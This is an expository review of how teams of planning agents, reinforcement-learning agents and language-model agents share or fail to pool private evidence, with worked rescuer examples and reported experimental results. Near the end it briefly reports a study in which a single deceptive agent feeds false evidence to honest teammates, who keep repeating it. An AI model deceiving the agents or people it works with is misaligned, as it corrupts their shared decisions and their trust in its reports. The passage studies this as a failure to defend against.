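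Garrido-Merchán gives an example with no hidden state. Two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. "Always send 0" and "always send 1" are equally good conventions. Two separate training runs may settle on different conventions, in which case the agents in each run score perfectly together, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends measuring cross-play, the score of agents from separate runs when paired.

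### Different beliefs, the same choice

Now suppose the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.9 before any signal arrives. A left signal raises a rescuer's belief in the left door to 0.973, and a right signal lowers it to 0.692. Either way, the best plan given that rescuer's own evidence is for both to enter the left door. The rescuers therefore choose the same door without needing to talk, even when their beliefs differ.

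Kundu and colleagues study teams in which each robot uses its own belief to choose a joint action for the whole team, then carries out its own part. They use the term "action consistency" for robots choosing the same joint action even when their beliefs differ. If the robots choose different joint actions, their parts may form a combination that none of them chose. For example, two robots at a narrow gap might each plan to go first while the other waits, and then collide.

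A robot cannot see its partner's belief, but it can work out which beliefs the partner might hold. The check has three steps:

1. The robot finds the best joint action given its own belief.
2. For everything the partner might have observed, the robot finds the joint action that the partner would then choose.
3. For everything the robot itself might have observed, as far as the partner knows, it finds the joint action that the partner would expect it to choose.

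If every case gives the same joint action, neither robot sends anything. The third step is needed because the partner runs the same check without knowing the robot's observations, and must also be able to conclude that they agree. If the cases give different joint actions, the robots send some of their observations and repeat the check. In the worst case they share all their observations, so the procedure always ends in agreement.

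Kundu and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that searched a grid for victims over 200 steps, with sensors that were wrong 25% of the time. Robots that never communicated chose different plans on almost 90% of steps. Robots that shared every observation always agreed, and sent 400 messages. Robots that used the check also always agreed, and sent 238 to 250 messages on average, depending on the prior. A looser version, which can accept a plan when the partner is only likely to choose it, needed as few as 167 messages, with the robots disagreeing on about 1% of steps. Both versions fail when the robots need to communicate but cannot. When the experimenters blocked communication on 30 of the 200 steps, robots using the strict check disagreed on 16 steps on average.

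The savings were smaller on data from real robots that mapped an indoor space with cameras. Over 30 runs, robots that shared nothing chose different plans in 38% of planning sessions. At its strictest setting, the looser version reduced this to 24%, but the robots had to share 82% as much visual data as under full sharing.

The rescuers can also agree on a bad plan. With a prior of 0.9, both receive right signals on 10% of nights. Each then believes "left" with probability 0.692, and both enter the left door. Their pooled belief in the left door is only 0.36, so they should both have gone right. Kundu and colleagues guarantee only that the plan is the best one on each robot's own evidence. They point out that a fixed plan agreed in advance cannot offer this, though in this example the two give the same result.

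### Reasoning over the partner's missing data

In December 2025, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman set a higher target, which is the plan the team would choose if it pooled all its data. Each agent considers every set of data its partner might hold, adds that data to its own, and finds the best joint action for the resulting pooled belief. The probability that joint action a is the team's best is then

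$$P(A^* = a \mid h) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid h)\; \mathbf{1}\big[a^*(h, d) = a\big]$$

Here h is what the agent knows, d is a possible set of the partner's unshared data, and a*(h, d) is the best joint action given both. If the most likely joint action has a probability above 1 − ε, the agent selects it. Otherwise it triggers communication.

A rescuer with a prior of 0.9 and a right signal assigns probability 0.615 to the colleague having a left signal. The two signals would then cancel, and the left door would be best. If the colleague also has a right signal, which has probability 0.385, the right door is best. With ε = 0.3, a probability of 0.615 is too low, so the rescuer triggers communication. A rescuer with a left signal never needs to trigger it, because the left door is best whatever the colleague received. If a trigger leads both rescuers to share their signals, they communicate on 42%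 of nights and average 8.56, the same as if they always shared. They average 8 if they always enter the left door.

The probabilities of the partner's data depend on how the observations arise. If two rescuers depended on the single relay but assumed independent signals, as Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman do, they would ask for a signal they already had. They would also switch to the right door after two signals for it, even though the pooled belief in the left door is still 0.692.

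The agent next works out how likely its partner is to select the same joint action. It goes through the partner's possible data again, repeating the whole calculation for each possibility from the partner's side, including the partner's uncertainty about the agent's data. The probability of action consistency is the total probability of the cases in which the partner makes the same choice.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both agents select the team's best plan. The product is correct only if the two events are independent, but both depend on the partner's data. Suppose the prior is even, ties go to the left door and ε is 0.4. For a rescuer whose signal points to the right door, the probability that entering that door together is best is 0.68, and so is the probability that the colleague will select it. The product is 0.46. But both events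 occur exactly when the colleague's signal also points right, so the true probability is 0.68. In other problems the product could be too high. It is correct when both probabilities are 1.

Finally, agents that have settled on a plan may still want to share data. Each agent compares the plan's expected reward given its own data with the expected reward given everyone's, averaged over what the partner might hold. In the experiments, agents communicate when this gap, as a fraction of the expected reward, exceeds a threshold δ. (The written definition has the inequality the other way round.)

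In the experiments, two agents look for fires on a grid and earn reward by reducing their uncertainty about which cells are burning. The agents agree on a useless plan in the paper's opening example. Each has just found its own cell empty but has not told the other, so each is unsure about the other's cell and both choose the plan in which they swap places. If they had shared their data, both would have moved to a third cell that neither had checked.

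In a similar case on a 2 × 2 grid, each agent had one unshared reading, and both readings showed that the cell to the right was empty. Agents that planned on their own data both moved right. Agents that reasoned about the data their partner might have both moved down, as a planner with all the data would. Over 25 runs, moving down scored −1.31 and moving right −1.37 when evaluated with all the data. On each agent's own data, moving down scored slightly worse, at about −1.55 against −1.54, because neither agent had the other's reading, which made down the better choice. When the agents also shared data after settling on the plan, their own scores rose to about −1.36.

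The larger test used a 4 × 4 grid with four planning sessions, two unshared readings per agent and 75 runs.

| Method | Sessions with different plans | Communication, relative to full sharing | Agents' own scores | Score given all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0% | 100% | −7.44, −7.44 | −7.44 |
| No sharing | 50% | 0% | −7.95, −8.18 | −7.57 |
| Earlier action-consistency check | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89, −7.93 | −7.55 |
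| Reasoning over missing data, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89, −8.08 | −7.45 |
| Reasoning over missing data, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.76, −7.81 | −7.42 |

The scores in the last column differ by much less than the spread between runs (about 0.4 or more), so the ranking is only suggestive. The agents also used ε = 0.8, which let them select a plan with as little as a 20% chance of being the best. That may be why they still chose different plans in a quarter of the sessions.

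The method covers only two agents, and each must know the other's past actions. It also compares fixed sequences of actions, which do not respond to later observations. The computation grows quickly with the amount of unshared data. If each agent holds ten unshared yes-or-no readings, an agent must consider about a million combinations.

### Sending only a suggested plan

Agents can reveal some of what they know just by recommending actions. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026), each agent first solves a planning problem in which it controls the whole team but sees only its own observations. At every step, it sends only the joint action that this solution recommends for its current belief.

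When an agent receives a recommended action, it deletes from its list of the sender's possible beliefs those that would have led the sender to recommend a different action. One agent acts as coordinator. It combines the remaining beliefs with its own, then finds and announces the best joint action for the result. Because everyone follows the announcement, the team's actions are compatible even though its members' beliefs still differ.

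With an even prior, a rescuer suggests "both enter the left door" only after a left signal, so the coordinator can work out both rescuers' signals from their suggestions. With a prior of 0.9 on the left door, each rescuer suggests it whatever their signal, so the coordinator can't rule out any signals and misses the nights when both pointed to the right door.

The coordinator combines beliefs by multiplying them, which counts a common prior more than once. In this example, it would choose the left door after two right signals even if it knew the colleague's belief exactly. Asmar and Kochenderfer also describe an exact method that reconstructs the observations behind each belief, but it needs much more memory and computation.

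They ran each task 2,000 times, and on most tasks the suggestions did nearly as well as full sharing. The table gives average rewards on five two-agent tasks. The third column of figures shows the results when agents send a more specific message, the number of the section of their policy that applies to their belief. Several sections can recommend the same joint action, so this message rules out more beliefs. The last four tasks are the ones where the suggestions lost the most compared with this message.

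| Task | Full sharing | Suggested joint action | Section of the policy | One agent's observations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| Box pushing, unreliable observations | 204.3 | 199.8 | 203.2 | 178.8 |
| Meeting on a 27-cell grid | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mars rovers, unknown starting state | 23.9 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Mars rovers, unknown starting state and an extra sampling site | 20.7 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 14.8 |

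On the tiger problem, the best published result without communication is 13.5. Asmar and Kochenderfer attribute the shortfalls to suggestions that rule out too few beliefs, but the length of the list of remaining beliefs does not explain them by itself. In box pushing, the list grew to 192 beliefs on average, and the team lost only 2% of the reward. In the two rover tasks, it grew to only two and three, and the team lost 17% and 13%. A long list does little harm if every belief on it leads to the same plan, but two beliefs that call for different plans force the coordinator to guess. It then picks the belief that the most routes lead to, which may not be the most probable one.

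The method assumes that messages are free and arrive perfectly, and that each agent knows the others' policies. Asmar and Kochenderfer leave open what happens when an agent is wrong about a teammate's policy or a teammate ignores the announced plan.

### Sending only when beliefs have drifted apart

*When to Communicate* (August 2026) instead reduces how often agents communicate. Each agent has a neural network that summarises its history in 128 numbers and turns this summary into a belief over eight unnamed categories. Agent i sends its summary to agent j only if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a fixed threshold, where the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

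$$D(b_i \,\|\, b_j) = \sum_k b_i(k) \log \frac{b_i(k)}{b_j(k)}$$

An agent receives the average of its teammates' summaries, and its network learns from reward how to use them.

With an even prior, this rule would work well for the rescuers. Conflicting signals give beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, which have a divergence of 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.5 the rescuers would communicate only when they were about to split up. With a prior of 0.9 on the left door, the rule fails, because the divergence does not measure how much evidence the agents have yet to share. When both signals point right, both rescuers have a belief of 0.692 in the left door and the divergence is 0, so they stay silent on the only nights when talking would change their plan. When the signals conflict, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, so one rescuer sends a message. The message changes nothing,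 because the left door is still best.

The rule also requires an agent to know its teammate's previous belief. The paper assumes every agent has this belief before any communication, but without a central computer, agents have to send it to each other. Sending eight numbers takes less bandwidth than sending 128, but agents would have to do so at every step. The paper's account of the first step is also inconsistent. It says every agent communicates because all beliefs start out uniform, but identical beliefs have zero divergence, which should keep the agents silent.

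In the main test, predators that see only the cells around them search a grid for stationary prey. The comparison method, IC3Net, learns from reward when to communicate. On a 20 × 20 grid with ten predators, agents using the divergence rule with a threshold of 0.5 succeeded in 42% of episodes and IC3Net in 31%, over five training runs each. Average episode lengths were close, at 73.8 and 75.3 steps respectively. The IC3Net paper had reported 52.4 steps on this task, but attempts to reproduce that result for the new paper failed. On a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net did better than the divergence rule at every threshold.

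These results do not show how close the rule comes to full sharing. The agents that always communicated used an older method called CommNet and never succeeded on the larger grid, so their performance was not an upper limit in this test.

In a third task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The divergence exceeded every threshold from 0.5 to 10, so the agents communicated at every step whichever threshold was used. Their average reward was −238 with a threshold of 0.5 and −218 with a threshold of 1. The threshold cannot explain this difference, which may reflect variation between training runs. The paper concludes that a threshold that suits one environment will not suit another.

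### What to spend messages on

The next table applies each rule to the rescue with a penalty of −20 for splitting up. The rescuers' beliefs are exact, ties go to the left door, and the divergence rule is given the colleague's belief directly.

| Rule | Nights with messages, prior 0.5 | Average score | Nights with messages, prior 0.9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, best joint policy | 0% | 0 | 0% | 8 |
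| Check that both choose the same plan | 100% | 6 | 0% | 8 |
| Reason over the partner's data, ε = 0.3 | 66% | 6 | 42% | 8.56 |
| Suggest a joint action | 100% | 6 | 100% | 8 |
| Communicate if the divergence exceeds 0.5 | 32% | 6 | 32% | 8 |
| Always exchange signals | 100% | 6 | 100% | 8.56 |

With an even prior, the rescuers could do better than the table suggests by sending only a decision. If rescuer 1 announces "both enter the left door" after a left signal, and the right door after a right signal, the team averages 6 with one message a night, whatever the penalty. Exchanging signals takes two messages, and the rescuers still need a rule for ties. Decisions are also usually much smaller than data, so robots with cameras may be able to send their planned movements but not their images.

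The 4 × 4 fire experiment also supports using communication to improve the decision rather than to increase certainty. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised communication from 12.5% to 62.5% of full sharing. The agents became more certain, and their own scores rose by 0.13 and 0.27 because this task rewards certainty itself, but the score given all the data barely moved, from −7.45 to −7.42. The rescuers' reward depends only on the victim's location and the doors they enter, so sharing signals after settling on a door would gain them nothing that night.

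Sharing evidence has advantages that don't appear in a single night's search. A rescuer's signal would still be useful the next night if the victim had not moved, while an agreed plan is soon out of date. To use an observation, the receiver needs to know how reliable it is, but not the sender's policy. Agents that rarely share also have more possibilities to consider at each step. In the simulated search by Kundu and colleagues, full sharing took about a second of computation for the whole run, while the looser check took between 53 and 409 seconds in the version that communicated least.

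The strongest reason to share evidence is that observations too weak to change any one agent's choice can together change the team's choice, as two right signals do with a prior of 0.9. Messages that carry only decisions leave out this evidence. Agents should therefore share their observations when the combined evidence they have not shared could overturn their plan. Otherwise, sharing only their decisions is enough. To tell which applies, they need a model of what their partners may have seen. Planners that start from a written Dec-POMDP have one, but agents that learn only from reward may not.

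## Whether trained teams infer the hidden state

Agents that learn only from reward can score well without forming any belief about the hidden state, because a fixed habit or the latest observation is sometimes enough. A team can fail for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Its members' combined observations may not be enough to determine the right action, in which case no discussion can help, or the members may have enough evidence between them but fail to combine it.

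### Benchmarks that reward little memory

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for cooperating agents. In each they trained some agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and others with a network that sees only the current observation. They counted memory as useful if it met two conditions. Recurrent agents had to score significantly higher over ten paired training runs, and their actions had to depend on memory in a way that the current observation did not explain. To test the second condition they estimated

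$$I(H; A \mid O)$$

which measures how much an agent's memory H reveals about its action A once its observation O is known. They compared each estimate with a baseline in which they had shuffled the agents' actions within each episode.

Memory influenced the agents' actions in all 37 scenarios but raised their scores in only 16.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | One agent's past predicts another's action |
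|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (points moving on a plane) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (combat, based on SMAC) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| MaBrax (one robot divided among agents) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original version | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The original Overcooked hides nothing from the agents, so memory could not have helped them infer a hidden state. Memory helped in half of the other 32 scenarios. The lack of a significant difference over ten runs does not prove that memory is useless, and a better learning method might make use of it. Tessera and colleagues stress that their diagnostics describe the policies that standard methods learn, not what each task requires.

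An agent can also act on a belief without any memory. Each rescuer follows a single signal, which contains everything the rescuer knows about the door. The audit therefore shows only that, in the 21 scenarios where memory did not help, a high score is no evidence that agents had learned to build up a belief over time.

The last column of the table is based on how well one agent's past predicts another's next action, given the other agent's own past. A shared hidden state can make this prediction possible even if neither agent influences the other. Suppose rescuer 1 receives a signal one step before rescuer 2, and each follows its own signal. Rescuer 1's signal then removes about 10% of the uncertainty about which door rescuer 2 will choose. The audit's estimates for two of the MPE tasks were about 12% and just over 15%.

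Another diagnostic estimates how much agent i's private history θᵢ helps to predict agent j's action, beyond agent j's own history:

$$I(\theta_i; a_j \mid \theta_j)$$

The estimate exceeded its baseline in 26 scenarios, which Tessera and colleagues interpret as a sign that teammates' private information matters there. But each agent in a Dec-POMDP chooses its action from its own history alone. Once that history is known, a teammate's information cannot improve the prediction of the action, so the exact value is zero for every joint policy. The positive estimates probably arise because the estimator groups moments at which agent j's histories are similar but not identical, and a teammate's correlated observations help distinguish them. Shuffling the actions does not expose this error because it also breaks the link between agent j's actions and its own history. The 26 scenarios are therefore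 weak evidence that agents rely on one another's private information.

### Conventions in place of inference

Agents can sometimes score well without observations. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step, and the team's reward is the accuracy of its predictions. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations and no record of their own actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with agents that followed fixed rules.

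| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the sighted ones because agents that train together can settle on predictable actions, which their teammates can anticipate without observing them. The sighted agents had learned much the same habit, and their actions depended little on their observations or memory. When the partners changed, the blind agents had no way to find out. The sighted agents received evidence about their new partners' behaviour but had not learned to use it.

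Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions and started each episode at a random point in the cycle. A learner had to infer that point from its observations. Recurrent agents learned to do this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The network in the original game had therefore learned a convention because the game rewarded one, not because it lacked the capacity to infer a hidden state.

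A team's score with its training partners cannot show that its members have learned beliefs about the hidden state or each other. Better evidence would be a score that drops when the experimenter removes the agents' memory, or a good score with partners whose behaviour the agents must infer. Methods such as Pritz and Leung's, which train a belief network on recordings of the true state, allow a more direct check because the researcher can compare the belief with the state.

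### When no one can see the deciding fact

Some failures are unavoidable because the team's observations do not contain the answer. Let Ω(x) be everything the team observes when the world is in state x, and let C(x) be the set of actions that are acceptable in that state. Heng proves that a policy guaranteed to choose an acceptable action exists exactly when, for every possible observation y,

$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

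A policy that reacts only to the observation y can act acceptably in every state if and only if all the states that produce the same y share an acceptable action. The policy chooses the same action in all of those states, so that action must be acceptable in each of them. If such an action exists for every y, the policy can choose it without the team knowing the state. For example, if a victim is in one of two rooms behind the same door, the rescuers can go through that door without knowing which room the victim is in.

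Discussion does not change the condition. Agents compute each message from their own observations and earlier messages, so states that produce the same joint observation lead to the same conversation and the same decision. Random choice helps only a little. If no two of k such states share an acceptable action, the team's probabilities of success in those states add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them the team succeeds with probability 1/k or less. A hint of b bits raises this limit to 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉. With three states, one bit allows a guaranteed success rate of at most 1/2, and two bits are enough to identify the state.

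These limits apply to guarantees, and a team with a good prior or informative signals can do much better on average. The two rescuers can never be certain from their signals where the victim is, so no policy is always correct. But when both signals point left, the victim is behind the left door 94% of the time.

Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks in which a language model, GPT-6 Sol, read a log of 60 events. In the log, three teams changed one shared setting, undid changes and reapplied them, and the model had to name the version currently in force. The last event was one of three operations, each of which left a different version in force. Each task had two forms, one that showed this event and one in which a redaction made the three operations look identical.

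| Arrangement | Correct, last event visible | Correct, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that cannot show the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that can show the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
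| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the arrangements that left the event hidden did significantly better than guessing, which would give about 13 of 40. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, not far above the true probability of 1/3. In these tasks, the agents could not have identified the state even by pooling all their information.

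A companion study gave 80 new tasks of this kind to two Claude models. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. When not told, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 13 and 21, depending on the arrangement, and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved at most 6. Guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event, even though the event always changed the version.

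The same condition applies to a single team member that must act before hearing from the others. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Minecraft. One agent sees an order for a crafting table, and its partner sees which agent must make it. The first agent should hand over wooden planks if the partner is to make the table, and a finished table otherwise. Its own view is the same in both cases, so without a message it succeeds at most half the time when the cases are equally likely. Here the joint observation does determine the right action, and one message from the partner is enough.

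Teams can also fail when everybody can see the relevant state. In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams used 57 to 72 runs in each of five trials. Showing them the running total reduced the median to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. Teams stayed within it when a program blocked the 21st command, or when the executor and the verifier had separate quotas of 14 and 6. The teams that saw the total shared the evidence they needed but had no rule for who could use the remaining runs. Similarly, the rescuers who agree on a belief of 0.5 still need a rule for choosing a door.

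### Two halves of an answer in a shared store

In the opposite case, the members of a team together have all the information they need for the answer but do not know that they are a team. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving notes. In a typical case, one agent had to add the digits of 659838, another had to add the digits of 861298, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 39 × 34 = 1326. Neither had the other's number. The remaining two agents had unrelated tasks. No prompt mentioned other agents, and each agent received the store as part of its own workspace, though all four shared it.

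Two researchers built the experiment separately, with 50 trials per condition in each version. When GPT-6 Astra agents could read each other's notes, both reported the right product in 49 trials in one version and 47 in the other. When each agent had a private store with an identical interface, there were no trials in which both were right. The agents still saved their own sums in all 50 trials, so the control removed only access to each other's notes. The two agents' joint information determined the answer in both conditions, but with private stores they had no way to pool it.

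Even with the shared store, agents pooled their information only if one saved its sum and the other checked the store afterwards. The standard prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". With this instruction, nearly all the GPT-6 Astra agents listed the store's contents after their partner had saved a sum, and all of those agents read the sum. Without it, none listed the contents again, and joint success fell from 49 trials to 1 in one version and from 47 to 0 in the other.

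Other models failed at the earlier step. In the main study's original version, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with half of the problem saved nothing in any of 100 trials, and no trial succeeded. When the experimenters placed both sums in the store beforehand, the same model succeeded in all 50 trials in both versions. The original trials therefore failed because the agents did not share their results.

These agents exchanged information but may not have held any belief about a teammate. Notes didn't include their author's name, so an agent could mistake a partner's note for its own. In one trial, the two agents with unrelated tasks each saved a result under the name "eighth_term". One then read the other's 77 instead of its own 52, dismissed the saved value as incorrect and submitted 52. The saved notes were not common information of the kind Nayyar and colleagues' coordinator requires, because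 no agent knew that the others could see them.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompts. When the second researcher first ran the experiment, using independently written prompts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded jointly in only 13 of 50 trials.

### Groups that hold the answer and miss it

Since 1985, psychologists have studied a harder version of the pooling problem, called the "hidden profile". The members of a group share some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also knows something the others do not. They can identify the right choice only by combining these private facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on facts only one member knows.

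Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know seven facts that make two of the three destinations look attractive. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first destination, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second destination, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Each of these four facts sounds minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

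Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The evidence was therefore usually sufficient, but the groups failed to pool it. Human groups had a similar problem on three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%.

Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents had failed to share facts or failed to reason about them.

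| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents usually found the right answer when the experimenters forced them to disclose everything, so the main obstacle was getting the facts into the discussion. Telling agents to share everything was less effective. In a separate test on three tasks, that instruction raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 23% to 47%, compared with 73% when it had all the facts. The agents did not know which of their facts were private, so they could not tell which ones the others needed.

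Free discussion also repeats the error of the single radio relay. When four agents favour the same destination because of the same seven facts, a vote counts the same evidence four times. The private facts, each known to only one agent, are then weighed against that apparent agreement.

The benchmark does not show how often this happens in ordinary work. An automatic procedure produced 57 of the 65 tasks, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. The models tested, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer the strongest available. Larger models did not reliably do better in groups. *CRAFT* (2026) reports the same for 15 models, using a task in which three agents see different views of a structure that the team must build.

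Agents may also struggle to compute with the information they receive. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for tasks such as finding a maximum or sorting a list among 2 to 100 agents, so each team as a whole again had all the evidence. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average. With GPT-OSS-120B, even pairs of agents had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent with all the data.

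The study attributes most of these failures to errors in combining information, because partial scores were much higher than success rates. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1's partial score was 88% and its success rate 62%. But the partial score on those tasks gives credit for answers that are close to correct. An agent could give a nearly correct total because it added badly or because one message never arrived, so the gap does not show which step failed.

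*TeamGym* (2026) offers a way to separate some of these causes. In its tests on legal, financial, medical and software problems, one agent receives all the key facts, a team receives the same facts divided among its members, or the team receives documents that contain them. The gap between the single agent and the team given the bare facts shows how much performance is lost in communication. The gap between the two teams shows how much is lost in finding the facts in the documents. Finding them can be the larger problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 715 recorded runs in which agents failed to retrieve the evidence they needed or matched it to the wrong question, and 300 in which they ignored or did not share available evidence.

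Training can make agents better at asking for information they lack. In an example from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one agent has information linking the singer Rihanna to the album *Unapologetic*, and another has information that she sings on an Eminem song from *The Marshall Mathers LP 2*. Before training, the second agent left this out and named a different Eminem album, which all four agents in the team adopted as their answer. After training, the first agent stated its fact and asked which Eminem album featured Rihanna, and the second replied with the missing fact.

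Openness helps only if the members report honestly. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents can reconstruct facts from scattered evidence, but that one deceptive agent holding a key piece seriously disrupts them. If nobody else holds that piece, the honest agents' observations may not determine the answer, and then discussion cannot recover it. The agents also kept passing on the false evidence after the deceiver had left. The paper recommends distinguishing first-hand evidence from repeated reports and checking where each report came from, which also guards against the double counting that arises when agents pool beliefs over a network with loops.
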